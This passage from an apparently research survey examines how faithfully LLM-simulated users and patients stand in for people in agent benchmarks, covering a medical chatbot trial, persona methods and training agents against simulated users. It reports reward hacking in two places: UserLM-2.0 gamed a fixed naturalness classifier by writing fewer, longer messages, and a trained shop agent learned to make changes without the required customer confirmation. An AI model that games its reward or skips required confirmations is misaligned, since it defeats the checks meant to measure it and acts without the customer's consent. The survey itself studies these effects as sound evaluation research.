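None of the three slope estimates for naming conditions is positive, so there is no sign that the simulation predicted which conditions people would recognise. Bean and colleagues report no relationship at all, which is a little too strong for ten scenarios, since the margins of error for GPT-4o and Command R+ also include a slope of 0.3. Perhaps GPT-4o and most people agree on which symptoms sound alarming, but naming the condition takes medical knowledge that GPT-4o has and most people lack.

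### The simulated patient's own knowledge

The score in this trial depends on what the user writes down at the end, whereas in most of the benchmarks described so far it depends on something the agent produces, such as a changed database, a piece of code or a diagnosis. A user model with medical knowledge could therefore write the right answer even if the assistant never gave it, and that answer would count toward the assistant's score.

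Let m be the share of conversations in which the assistant mentions a relevant condition. Let k be the share of those in which the user includes one in the final answer, and s the share of the remaining conversations in which the user names one anyway. Then

accuracy = m × k + (1 − m) × s.

With people, the assistant named a correct condition in 68.6% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of people's answers were correct, so people passed on what they heard at most about 50% of the time. Simulated participants were correct 60.7% of the time, which has several possible explanations. If the assistant named a correct condition as often as it did with people, and the simulated participants never supplied one themselves, they must have passed on what they heard 88% of the time. If they instead passed it on only 50% of the time, they must have supplied the answer themselves in 84% of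 the conversations where the assistant failed to. They may also have described the symptoms more fully, which would have led the assistant to name a correct condition more often.

All three would make the simulated participants unrealistic, but only the second would credit the assistant with knowledge it had not conveyed. Medical knowledge could also raise k, because someone who already suspects bleeding around the brain will know which of the assistant's suggestions to write down.

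GPT-4o had the medical knowledge, since it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it saw the scenarios as an assistant. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, but the instruction or the role seems to have had some effect, because the same model scored 34 points lower, at 60.7%, as a participant. Bean and colleagues don't test how much of the 60.7% came from the user model's own knowledge, so it is an inference that this knowledge explains the high scores.

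It would be easy to test whether simulated participants answer from the user model's own knowledge. One could count how often their final answers include a relevant condition that the assistant never mentioned. One could also add a simulated control group, giving the same user model the same prompt and questions but no assistant. If it named a relevant condition 60% of the time on its own, the conversations would have added nothing. The same control would be useful for any benchmark that scores what the user has learned, such as one that tests a tutoring agent by giving the simulated pupil an exam.

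### What the trial leaves open

Bean and colleagues collected their human data between August and October 2024, using models that are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people would benefit. The participants were also not ill. They earned £2.25 for working through written scenarios, without the worry that real symptoms cause, and had no real symptoms to check if the assistant asked about something the scenario didn't cover.

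Bean and colleagues preregistered the trial with people, but they added the simulation later to help explain the results, so no published plan fixed the simulation's user model, prompt or analysis in advance. They used only one user model and one prompt, so it's unclear whether a different simulated patient would have predicted people's results better. The simulation included three assistants, but the analysis compares scenarios and doesn't examine whether simulated participants would rank the assistants in the same order as people.

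Some newer tests of medical chatbots have no human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test was closer to an exam than to a consultation, because the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask clarifying questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on both exam-style questions and messages worded as a patient might word them. More natural messages are an improvement, but the writer of a prepared message still has to think of leaving out the detail a frightened person would forget.

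### Expert ratings of simulated patients

Developers more often check a simulated patient by asking clinicians whether it seems real. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark based on general practice records, two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each of the simulated patient's turns.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study with simulated psychiatric patients. GPT-5.6 Terra played two versions of each of 30 patients. One version received only the clinical case and an instruction to play the patient. The other received a detailed profile with a personality, a life story and rules about what to reveal and when. Two psychology experts each interviewed one version of every patient, without knowing which version it was.

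| | Case only | Detailed profile |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity, out of 5 | 3.47 | 4.50 |
| Expert's first diagnosis was the intended one | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Revealed too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Expressed itself artificially | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The experts clearly found the second version more convincing. It is less clear what a rating of 4.50 means, because the experts didn't interview any real patients for comparison and nobody has validated the rating form. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that their simulated patients are equivalent to real ones.

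The improvement in diagnosis is ambiguous too. Diagnosis improved in five cases and got worse in none, which could be chance (p = 0.06). Even if the improvement is real, it may come from hints in the profiles. The model that wrote them knew the diagnosis, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that its additions may reveal it.

The same paper includes interviews with 101 human volunteers, which showed something the simulated patients could not. Mohammadi and colleagues compared two ways of diagnosing patients from a transcript: a simple prompt and a system that consults a diagnostic manual. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the number of correct diagnoses from the two methods differed by at most one on the same interviews with 53 simulated patients.

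Psychologists judged that 58 of the 101 human transcripts didn't support any diagnosis. The system correctly withheld a diagnosis in 39 of those, and the simple prompt did so in only 27. The simulated patients could not have revealed this difference, however authentic each one seemed, because they all had disorders and withholding a diagnosis from them was always a mistake.

Ratings also depend on how the expert interprets ambiguous behavior. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be* (2026), two experts rated how the assistants communicated in twelve conversations from Bean and colleagues' trial. When one assistant didn't respond, one expert thought it was a technical problem and the other thought it was hostile. The experts rated assistants, not patients, but a simulated patient's silence would be just as ambiguous.

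### Comparing transcripts

Comparing transcripts provides measurements instead of an expert's impression. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 21 interviews in which human actors played patients with breathing problems. They gave ten models the clinician's lines one at a time, and each model wrote the patient's replies.

Actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o was close at 11.8, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. Every model used fewer interjections and fillers than the actors did and kept more closely to the clinician's last question. Overall, the simulated patients sounded more negative than the actors, particularly more fearful. No model was closest to the actors on every measure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest in how often it repeated words, but its replies were longer than the actors'.

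Every model answered the same questions, so differences between their replies can't be due to the clinician. But this design rules out measuring effects on an agent, such as whether it would have skipped a question or reached a different diagnosis. If a simulated patient reveals its whole smoking history in the first reply, the clinician's next line is still whatever followed the actor's reply. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues also didn't check whether people would agree with their measures.

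*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depression patients with people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations. The simulated patients wrote longer messages and improved faster than the people did. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were describing their problems in repetitive, "stuck" terms, while the simulated ones began moving on to reflection and change by about the third turn. When 20 mental health professionals chose between pairs of simulators, their preferences agreed closely with the benchmark's ranking (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the benchmark measures what professionals recognise as patient-like. But on τ-bench, how human a simulated customer seemed was almost unrelated to how well it predicted an agent's success with people, and the same could be true of simulated patients.

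### Plausible patients who are too similar

An expert who reads one transcript at a time can't see if simulated patients all have the same symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested for this by having 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. One was the PHQ-9, which scores how often someone has had each of nine depression symptoms, for a total from 0 to 27. The paper compared the models' answers with those of people in a large US health survey who had the same totals, so a difference in overall severity can't explain the results.

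Real people with fairly severe depression often have some symptoms and not others. One may sleep badly and lose interest in everything, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. The simulated patients had nearly every symptom to a moderate degree. At total scores from 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. Two real respondents also differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients did.

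People playing patients seem to make this mistake less than models do, if at all. In another dataset, students pretended to have been injured, in a made-up scenario where this would reduce their tuition. They answered "not at all" to questions about trauma symptoms 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, while models playing injured students did so at most 37% as often. Only 39 students pretended, but the result gives some support to using actors and paid participants as stand-ins for real patients.

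An agent's measured accuracy also depended on how similar the simulated patients were. *The Average Patient* tested an agent that interviewed simulated patients and rated their symptoms. Some patients received only a severity level, such as "moderate", and others received the answers of a real survey respondent. The agent placed 42% to 61% of the patients with real answers in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those with just a severity level.

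Most of that gap seems to come from the simulated patients rather than the agent. On the questionnaire, models told they were mildly depressed had a median total of 12, above the mild band's upper limit of 9, so an agent that rates such a patient accurately is marked wrong on severity. The models may have interpreted "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10, but two of them also scored above the mild band when the prompt said only that their daily life was mildly affected.

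The patients with only a severity had almost all of the first eight symptoms, so an agent that simply reported every symptom as present would have looked as good as one that responded to what the patient said. With the real answers, 18.8% of those symptoms were absent. The assessment agent was correct on 96% to 98% of the symptoms, while an agent that always reported a symptom as present would have been correct on about 81%.

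## Attempts to make simulated users more faithful

Simulated users tend to be more forthcoming, more polite and more alike than real people. Researchers have tried to correct this by adding instructions to the prompt, giving the model a profile of a real person, and training a user model on messages that people wrote.

### Instructions that models exaggerate

Some τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer how to behave, for example, "You are extremely distraught." *RealUserSim*, a Salesforce study (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), compared how user models act on such instructions. GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now," while Llama 3 70B added stage directions that described sobbing and choking back tears. Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration "directive amplification."

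They then had GPT-4o remove the behavioural instructions from the tasks and keep the facts. GPT-5-mini's average message shrank from 1,218 characters to 514, while GPT-4o's tone hardly changed. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the average success rate across six user models rose from 61.4% to 68.4% on retail tasks and stayed at about 48% on airline tasks.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that behavioural instructions make scores with different user models impossible to compare, but the highest and lowest retail scores were still 26.3 points apart after the instructions were removed, the same as before. Some of the instructions may also have been part of the test, since a customer who insists on a forbidden refund shows whether the agent gives in. Removing them may simply have made the tasks easier.

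### A program that writes the personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* replaces hand-written instructions with an automated search called Persona Policies, or PPol. The method starts with a task and four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A Python program has a language model write ten personas for the task, and each is added to the simulated user's prompt. Another model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps the versions that score best, leaving the user model unchanged.

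The score has two parts. A classifier uses 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back, to estimate the probability that a person wrote them. A coverage score rewards personas that spread across the range of human behaviour, which prevents the search from converging on one convincing persona.

On retail tasks, the classifier's average probability that the customer was human rose from 0.11 with the default simulated user to 0.78 with the evolved personas, compared with 0.95 for people. Simply asking a model for ten personas gave 0.29. The successful programs wrote concrete instructions, such as to give only one requested detail at a time. In the paper's blind test, judges took PPol's customers for people 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people, so the improvement was not limited to the classifier's scores.

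### Profiles of 7,275 people

RealUserSim bases its instructions to the user model on individual people's conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o reads one person's conversations and writes a profile of up to 15 commands, with examples from that person's messages. One profile includes a command to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and quotes "hmm i think the older people". A profile may also include details such as age and education, some of them guessed. Zhu and colleagues made 7,275 of these profiles without training a model.

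GPT-4o played the user in replays of 600 real conversations, with and without the real user's profile. A GPT-4o judge then compared each replay with the original and decided whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions.

| Share of conversations that matched on | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
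| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order of the conversation | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge nearly always matched, which hides how poor the other four results were at first. Their average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%.

Part of that rise may have occurred because most profiles drew on the same conversation that the test then tried to reproduce. This was true in 530 of the 600 cases, and in 150 of those the profile drew on nothing else. Zhu and colleagues deleted the examples taken from that conversation but kept the commands. The test therefore shows how well GPT-4o can follow a description of someone's style, but it is weaker evidence that a profile predicts how the person would behave in a new conversation.

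Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated τ-bench customers. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. They describe this as a realistic stress test. But the effect on retail tasks ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 5.7, depending on the user model. Treating the six user models as a sample gives standard errors of about 2.5 points for airline and 3 for retail, so neither fall is clearly different from zero. The largest loss came with gpt-oss-20b, but Zhu and colleagues say this model ignores the message containing the profile, in which case the profile can't have caused the loss.

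The failed conversations are more informative:

- A customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed". The agent cancelled four instead of two.
- A customer who was supposed to ask for compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent treated this as a request to cancel.
- A customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant profile, it agreed to cancel at the first opportunity.

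A careful agent would have asked the first customer which reservations to cancel. The second customer asked for the wrong thing, and the third broke its instructions. Each conversation lowers the agent's score by the same amount.

### Profiles that predict people's ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving simulated users profiles helps predict how people rate assistants. In the study, 107 participants held 909 conversations with nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document, and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then extracted a profile from each conversation, covering what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted. It used the profile to play that person in a conversation with the same assistant, which a GPT-4o judge then rated.

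Dou and colleagues divided the conversations for each task into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty or type of document. Without profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. With the best profiles, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

A longer profile wasn't always better. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the student interacted, for example by asking for clarification. GPT-4o also followed these instructions less reliably when the profile contained other details. A profile that described only writing style hardly improved the correlation, probably because assistants can cope with typos and missing punctuation.

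The correlations may be somewhat too high, because each profile came from the conversation it helped to reproduce. If a confusing tutor made a student ask for many explanations, the profile would describe a student who often asks for them, and the simulated student would then do so with the same tutor. The 27 groups also mix differences between assistants with differences between tasks, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right ranking of assistants.

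Dou and colleagues then tested 18 assistants with one fixed set of profiles, which avoids the first problem. Simulated students reached the right answer 90% of the time with GPT-5, but only 48% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% with Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. All these models are old now. The Gemini result could reflect poor tutoring or the way GPT-4o plays a student, and there were no human conversations with Gemini to show which.

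### Training on the human side of the conversation

Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages. It receives the conversation so far and a short summary of what the person wanted, and learns to predict the person's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant.

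An AI-text detector gave the opening messages of the larger version, UserLM-8B, an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8B was also better at staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, while UserLM-8B did so 6% of the time.

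Naous and colleagues then had a GPT-4o assistant solve maths and coding problems with each simulated user. Its score was 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. They conclude that the more realistic user exposes the assistant's weaknesses. The results for each kind of problem suggest a different explanation:

| | Facts revealed by GPT-4o | Facts revealed by UserLM-8B | Score with GPT-4o | Score with UserLM-8B |
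|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 97.1% | 76.5% | 85% | 46% |
| Coding | 79.1% | 76.6% | 70% | 63% |

Judging from the overall averages, only about 30% of the problems were maths, but they accounted for about 70% of the fall. Every fact in the maths problems was necessary. If the user never mentions that some of Jay's snowballs melt, for example, no assistant can work out how long he needs to make 60. The simulated user revealed an average of 76.5% of the facts in maths problems, so at least 23.5% of those conversations lacked a necessary fact, and the true share could be much higher. In coding, where the two simulated users revealed similar amounts, the score fell by only 7 points.

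Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret. UserLM-8B added its own requirements in 45.5% of coding conversations, such as a new function name, and the original tests may not have allowed for them. Naous and colleagues also discarded any message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem. The assistant therefore received information at a pace set partly by this limit, rather than only by what the model had learned from people.

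### Sounding human and finishing the task

Gul and colleagues set out to remove this conflict between human-likeness and role adherence. They trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, first on human messages and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good conversations. The reward is

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the model copies its brief, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the model conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the user's side of the conversation as a real person's, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the model ends the conversation after conveying every requirement and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too soon.

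Gul and colleagues retrained the classifier every 25 steps. The model had learned within 75 steps to get the maximum score from a fixed classifier by writing fewer and much longer messages.

They call a conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the requirements and fools at least one of three detectors.

| User | Requirements conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid |
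|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| People | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Complex tasks remain a problem. The share of UserLM-2.0's conversations that were valid fell from 91% on tasks with one requirement to 13% on tasks with seven, while for people it fell from 88% to 82%. Mia Li's airline booking, an ordinary τ-bench task, has more than seven requirements, so it may be too complex for this kind of model.

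Reinforcement learning clearly helped the model convey its requirements, but it's less clear that it made the model sound more human. The average score from Pangram, a commercial detector, rose from 50.7 to 59.2, but scores from the other two detectors, which Gul and colleagues trained, fell from 50.7 to 36.1 and from 25.3 to 9.4. The share of conversations that fooled a detector still rose because a conversation counted if it fooled any of the three.

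This reward also covers only part of role adherence. It checks that the simulated user conveys every requirement, but not that it withholds some facts until the agent asks, as a τ²-bench customer must. WildChat users also had no phone or other tools to operate, unlike some τ²-bench customers. Training on human behaviour can still carry over to such tasks, since *OdysSim* (2026) reports large gains for its trained model on the User-Sim Index, where most earlier models of this kind did badly.

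### A deliberately bad shop assistant

A simulated user might imitate people well with one agent and badly with another. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,146 conversations in which 897 participants shopped for clothes. Participants didn't know there were two recommenders. The good one tried to help, while the bad one misread keywords, went off on tangents and searched with incomplete product data. Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good recommender and 0.16 with the bad one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good one and 0.23 with the bad one.

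Meshi and colleagues built three simulated users from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if it got too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations at each turn. For the third, they fine-tuned the model on the participants' messages.

*ConvApparel*, Google's own summary of the research (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), describes a counterfactual test of three simulated users. Two were based on human data and saw only conversations with a good recommender before they talked to a bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. The third, which had only instructions, mostly stayed polite and patient.

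Such a test is useful for comparing agents, because a simulated user that is realistic with a good agent but too patient with a bad one would make the two look more alike than they are.

The evidence covers only one change of agent, and some of it is weak. A language model judged how frustrated the simulated users were, but its judgments of real conversations correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (0.17), as did those of human observers (0.12). The drop in how many recommendations people accepted was not statistically significant, so reproducing it with simulated users is little evidence that they are faithful.

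None of the three sounded human, so a simulated user can evidently react in the right direction without writing like a person. A trained classifier gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being real, and a simple method based on counts of words and word pairs could distinguish real from simulated conversations 92% of the time.

### Failing for the same reasons as people

*CUEing User Simulators* examines whether an agent fails with simulated users for the same reasons as with people. Its method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), learns from customer-service and general conversations. For each conversation, a language model compares what the person wrote with what four simulated users would have written, and turns the differences into commands. Small models then learn to compress a conversation into a list of numbers and to write commands from such a list. The list can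 come from a real conversation or be sampled at random. The resulting commands go into the prompt of an ordinary user model, along with eight examples of human messages.

The test used 483 of the human conversations with GPT-5.2 that Zhou and colleagues had collected. With help from a language model, the researchers decided whether the agent, the user or the environment had caused each failure, and sorted the agent's failures into types. They compared the mix of types using the total variation distance:

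TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i and q_i are the shares of type i with people and with simulated users. If half of an agent's failures with people are wrong refunds and half are missed requests, but the split with simulated users is 80 to 20, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

The table shows how much each simulated user differed from people, so lower numbers are better. The third column is the gap in the agent's success rate, and the fourth is the gap in the share of failures caused by the user, both in percentage points.

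| User model | Added persona | Success rate | User's share of failures | TVD of agent's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 9 | 8 | 0.24 |
| | PPol | 22 | 32 | 0.33 |
| | RealUserSim | 11 | 44 | 0.33 |
| | CUE | 9 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | None | 21 | 12 | 0.35 |
| | PPol | 34 | 67 | 0.58 |
| | RealUserSim | 32 | 62 | 0.59 |
| | CUE | 12 | 6 | 0.35 |

PPol's personas made Gemini sound more human, according to the kind of classifier PPol uses, but moved its results further from people's on all three measures. CUE did much better than the other two persona methods. Compared with using no persona, CUE helped with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 mini, and widened the gap from people's success rate with Llama 3.1 8B from 21 points to 35.

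The comparison slightly favours CUE, which had examples of human messages, while RealUserSim ran without its own. In these runs, CUE also encoded the finished human conversation, which might contain hints of how the conversation ended. But randomly sampled personas gave almost the same gaps in success rate, 10 points with GPT-5.4 mini and 12 with Gemini, so such hints probably don't explain much.

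### When a lower score is not more realistic

Since simulated users often inflate agents' scores, a lower score can look like progress. To check, one can split the success rate R into two factors:

R = (1 − d) × s.

Here d is the share of episodes that fail because of the user or the environment, and s is the agent's success rate in the remaining episodes. A realistic but demanding user should lower s, while a user model that forgets its task raises d.

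In the CUE experiments, the agent's R of 61% and s of 75% with people put d at 0.19. With UserLM-8B, R was 22% and s was 70%, so

d = 1 − 0.22/0.70 = 0.69.

Leaving out failures that the agent didn't cause, it did almost as well with UserLM-8B as with people. If UserLM-8B had caused failures only as often as people did, the agent's score would have been about 0.81 × 0.70, or 57%, close to the human result. The agent therefore scored very low mostly because UserLM-8B couldn't carry out its task as the user. The gap from the success rate with people was 39 points with UserLM-8B and 21 points with an ordinary Llama model given no persona.

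### Five different targets

Researchers check simulated users against at least five targets:

| Target | What should match | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Style | How users write | An AI-text detector |
| Behaviour | What users reveal, ask and object to | The change in frustration with a bad agent |
| Failure causes | Why episodes fail | The user's share of failures |
| Success rate | How often the agent succeeds | The outcome calibration error |
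| Agent ranking | Which agent does better | A rank correlation across agents |

A simulated user can pass a test of style and still fail a test of behaviour. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes eloquently as a vegan and then selects meat.

An agent's success rate with simulated users can be close to its rate with human users even when the causes of failure differ. With GPT-5.4 mini and randomly drawn RealUserSim profiles, the two rates were 5 points apart, the smallest gap in the CUE comparison, but the share of failures attributed to the user differed by 38 points.

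A realistic conversation also does not guarantee a realistic result. When CUE and RealUserSim replayed SimulatorArena's writing tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, their ratings for the interaction differed from those of the human conversations by similar amounts, 1.33 points out of 10 for CUE and 1.39 for RealUserSim. But their ratings for the finished document differed by 2.21 points for CUE and 5.80 for RealUserSim.

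If a simulated user raises or lowers every agent's success rate by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, however large the change. But even small errors can reverse the ranking if they differ between agents. For example, if two agents succeed 60% and 50% of the time with people but 54% and 56% of the time with a simulated user, each rate is off by only 6 points, but the agents are ranked in the wrong order.

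Most benchmarks are meant to rank agents, but few of these studies tested rankings made with simulated users. The CUE and RealUserSim experiments on customer service each used only one agent, and ConvApparel used two recommenders that were designed to differ. SimulatorArena comes closest, with human ratings of nine assistants, but its main correlations also reflect task difficulty.

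## Training and testing an agent with the same simulated user

Developers also use simulated users to train agents. Over thousands of training conversations, an agent can learn how one user model behaves. If the same model then simulates the user in the test, the score reflects both the agent's skill at the task and its adaptation to that user model.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. With a simulated user, each attempt is a whole conversation. The agent writes messages and calls tools, the simulated user replies, and a reward function scores the result, often by checking the final state of the database, as τ-bench does. Training changes the agent but not the user model.

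The experiments below all use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the agent attempts each task several times. An attempt with reward R_i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose an agent tries to book Mia Li's flight eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes everything the agent wrote in the successful conversations more likely, whether or not it helped. Bao and colleagues point out that a turn asking for a missing date gets the same credit as a turn repeating a failed search if both occur in the same conversation.

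### Learning the user's habits

An agent can earn more reward by getting better at its job or by adapting to the simulated user's habits. If the simulated user tends to reveal information too early, the agent may never learn to ask questions. If the simulated user agrees to almost anything, guessing works as well as asking, as when GPT-4o guessed that Mia Li had three bags. If the simulated user always raises its unfinished requests before ending the conversation, the agent doesn't have to keep track of them.

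Bao and colleagues observed one such habit, acting without the customer's confirmation, in an agent trained on τ²-bench's shop tasks. The policy for these tasks requires an explicit yes before any change. When the researchers hid the "yes" from the agent, Qwen3.5-4B asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time before training. After training with a simulated user whose replies always arrived in full, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so the agent had nothing to gain by waiting for an answer that was almost always yes.

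Quality checks on a simulated user may miss habits that an agent could exploit. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* deliberately gave simulated users faults and tested whether four existing sets of measures could detect them. None detected a user that favoured one agent, and some overall scores were higher for users instructed to accept broken work.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its simulated user kept doing well with that user during training, but its success with GPT-4.1 as the user rose and then fell. A developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have missed this decline and seen no reason to stop training.

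### Separating skill from familiarity

Take two copies of an agent, and train a₁ with user 1 and a₂ with user 2. Testing both agents with both users gives an estimate of the familiarity effect:

F = [R(a₁, 1) + R(a₂, 2)] / 2 − [R(a₁, 2) + R(a₂, 1)] / 2.

The formula works like the earlier one for λ, the same-model advantage, so overall differences between the agents or between the users cancel out. F is an agent-user interaction effect produced by training.

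Calculating F requires more than one test user. In *UserRL* (2025), agents trained with GPT-4o as the user generally did better than agents trained with Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o also played the user in the test. *UserRL* suggests that the likely reason is the agents' familiarity with GPT-4o. GPT-4o might also be a better user to train with, and testing the same agents with Qwen3-32B would have helped separate the two explanations.

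Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test across users. They trained copies of a small chat assistant with different simulated users, all based on Qwen2.5-14B. One had only a prompt telling it to role-play a user, while another had been fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Judge models scored the conversations, here out of 100:

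| Assistant | Tested with the role-playing user | Tested with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user but are 9.6 points apart with the fine-tuned user, and F is 4.7. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did at least as well as the other in both tests, so training with one user doesn't necessarily produce an agent that works only with that user. Suh and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned user exposed the assistant to a wider range of behaviour.

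### Two sizes of gpt-oss

In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues made the same comparison on τ²-bench's shop tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with either gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user, then tested each agent with both users after four and after eight epochs (passes through the training tasks). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training user | Epochs | Tested with gpt-oss-20b | Tested with gpt-oss-120b |
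|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |

After four epochs, both agents had improved by 5.9 points when tested with the simulated user they were trained with. With the other user, the agent trained with gpt-oss-120b improved by only 2.0 points, and the agent trained with gpt-oss-20b got 2.9 points worse. A developer who tested each agent only with its training user would have missed this difference. Each agent beat the other when tested with its own training user, by 3.9 points when that user was gpt-oss-20b and by 8.8 points when it was gpt-oss-120b. F is 6.4.

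After eight epochs, the pattern was gone. The agent trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 3 points higher than the other agent when both were tested with gpt-oss-20b as the user. They tied when tested with gpt-oss-120b, and F was −1.5. Neither user model was reliably better for training.

All of these differences could be noise. The test had 34 tasks, run three times each, so 3.9 points is four episodes out of 102 and 8.8 points is nine. If the episodes are independent, F has a standard error of about 4.9 points. That doesn't include variation between training runs, and the study trained each agent only once. In another of the paper's experiments, three training runs with identical settings finished up to 6.1 points apart. Bao and colleagues don't claim a stable advantage for either user model. The study is more useful as an example of how to test for the effect of familiarity than as an estimate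 of the effect's size.

### One user model with part of its replies missing

In their main experiment, the masking study mentioned earlier, Bao and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b as the user and controlled only how much of its replies reached the agent. After the opening message, each sentence had a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The simulated user still saw its own full messages, so it didn't know what the agent had missed. If a customer's order number was masked, the agent had to ask for it again or look it up.

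If agents mainly learn to cope with the kind of user they practise with, training with missing sentences should help when sentences are missing. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-4B, on the shop tasks and on booking tasks from another benchmark, ToolWOZ:

| Replies during training | Shop, full replies | Shop, 40% masked | Booking, full replies | Booking, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
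| Full | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with masked replies didn't help. F is 2.4 points for the shop tasks and −0.1 for the booking tasks, both well within the noise. In the shop, masking lowered this agent's score by only about 8 points, compared with about 13 for the other trained agent. This doesn't show that it is more robust, because it lost less only by starting lower, and it still did slightly worse than the other agent with masked replies.

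Getting agents to ask more questions didn't help much either. On the booking tasks, a prompt that warned agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a masked turn, but changed their success by less than 2 points. Bao and colleagues think the agents couldn't tell which requirement was still open.

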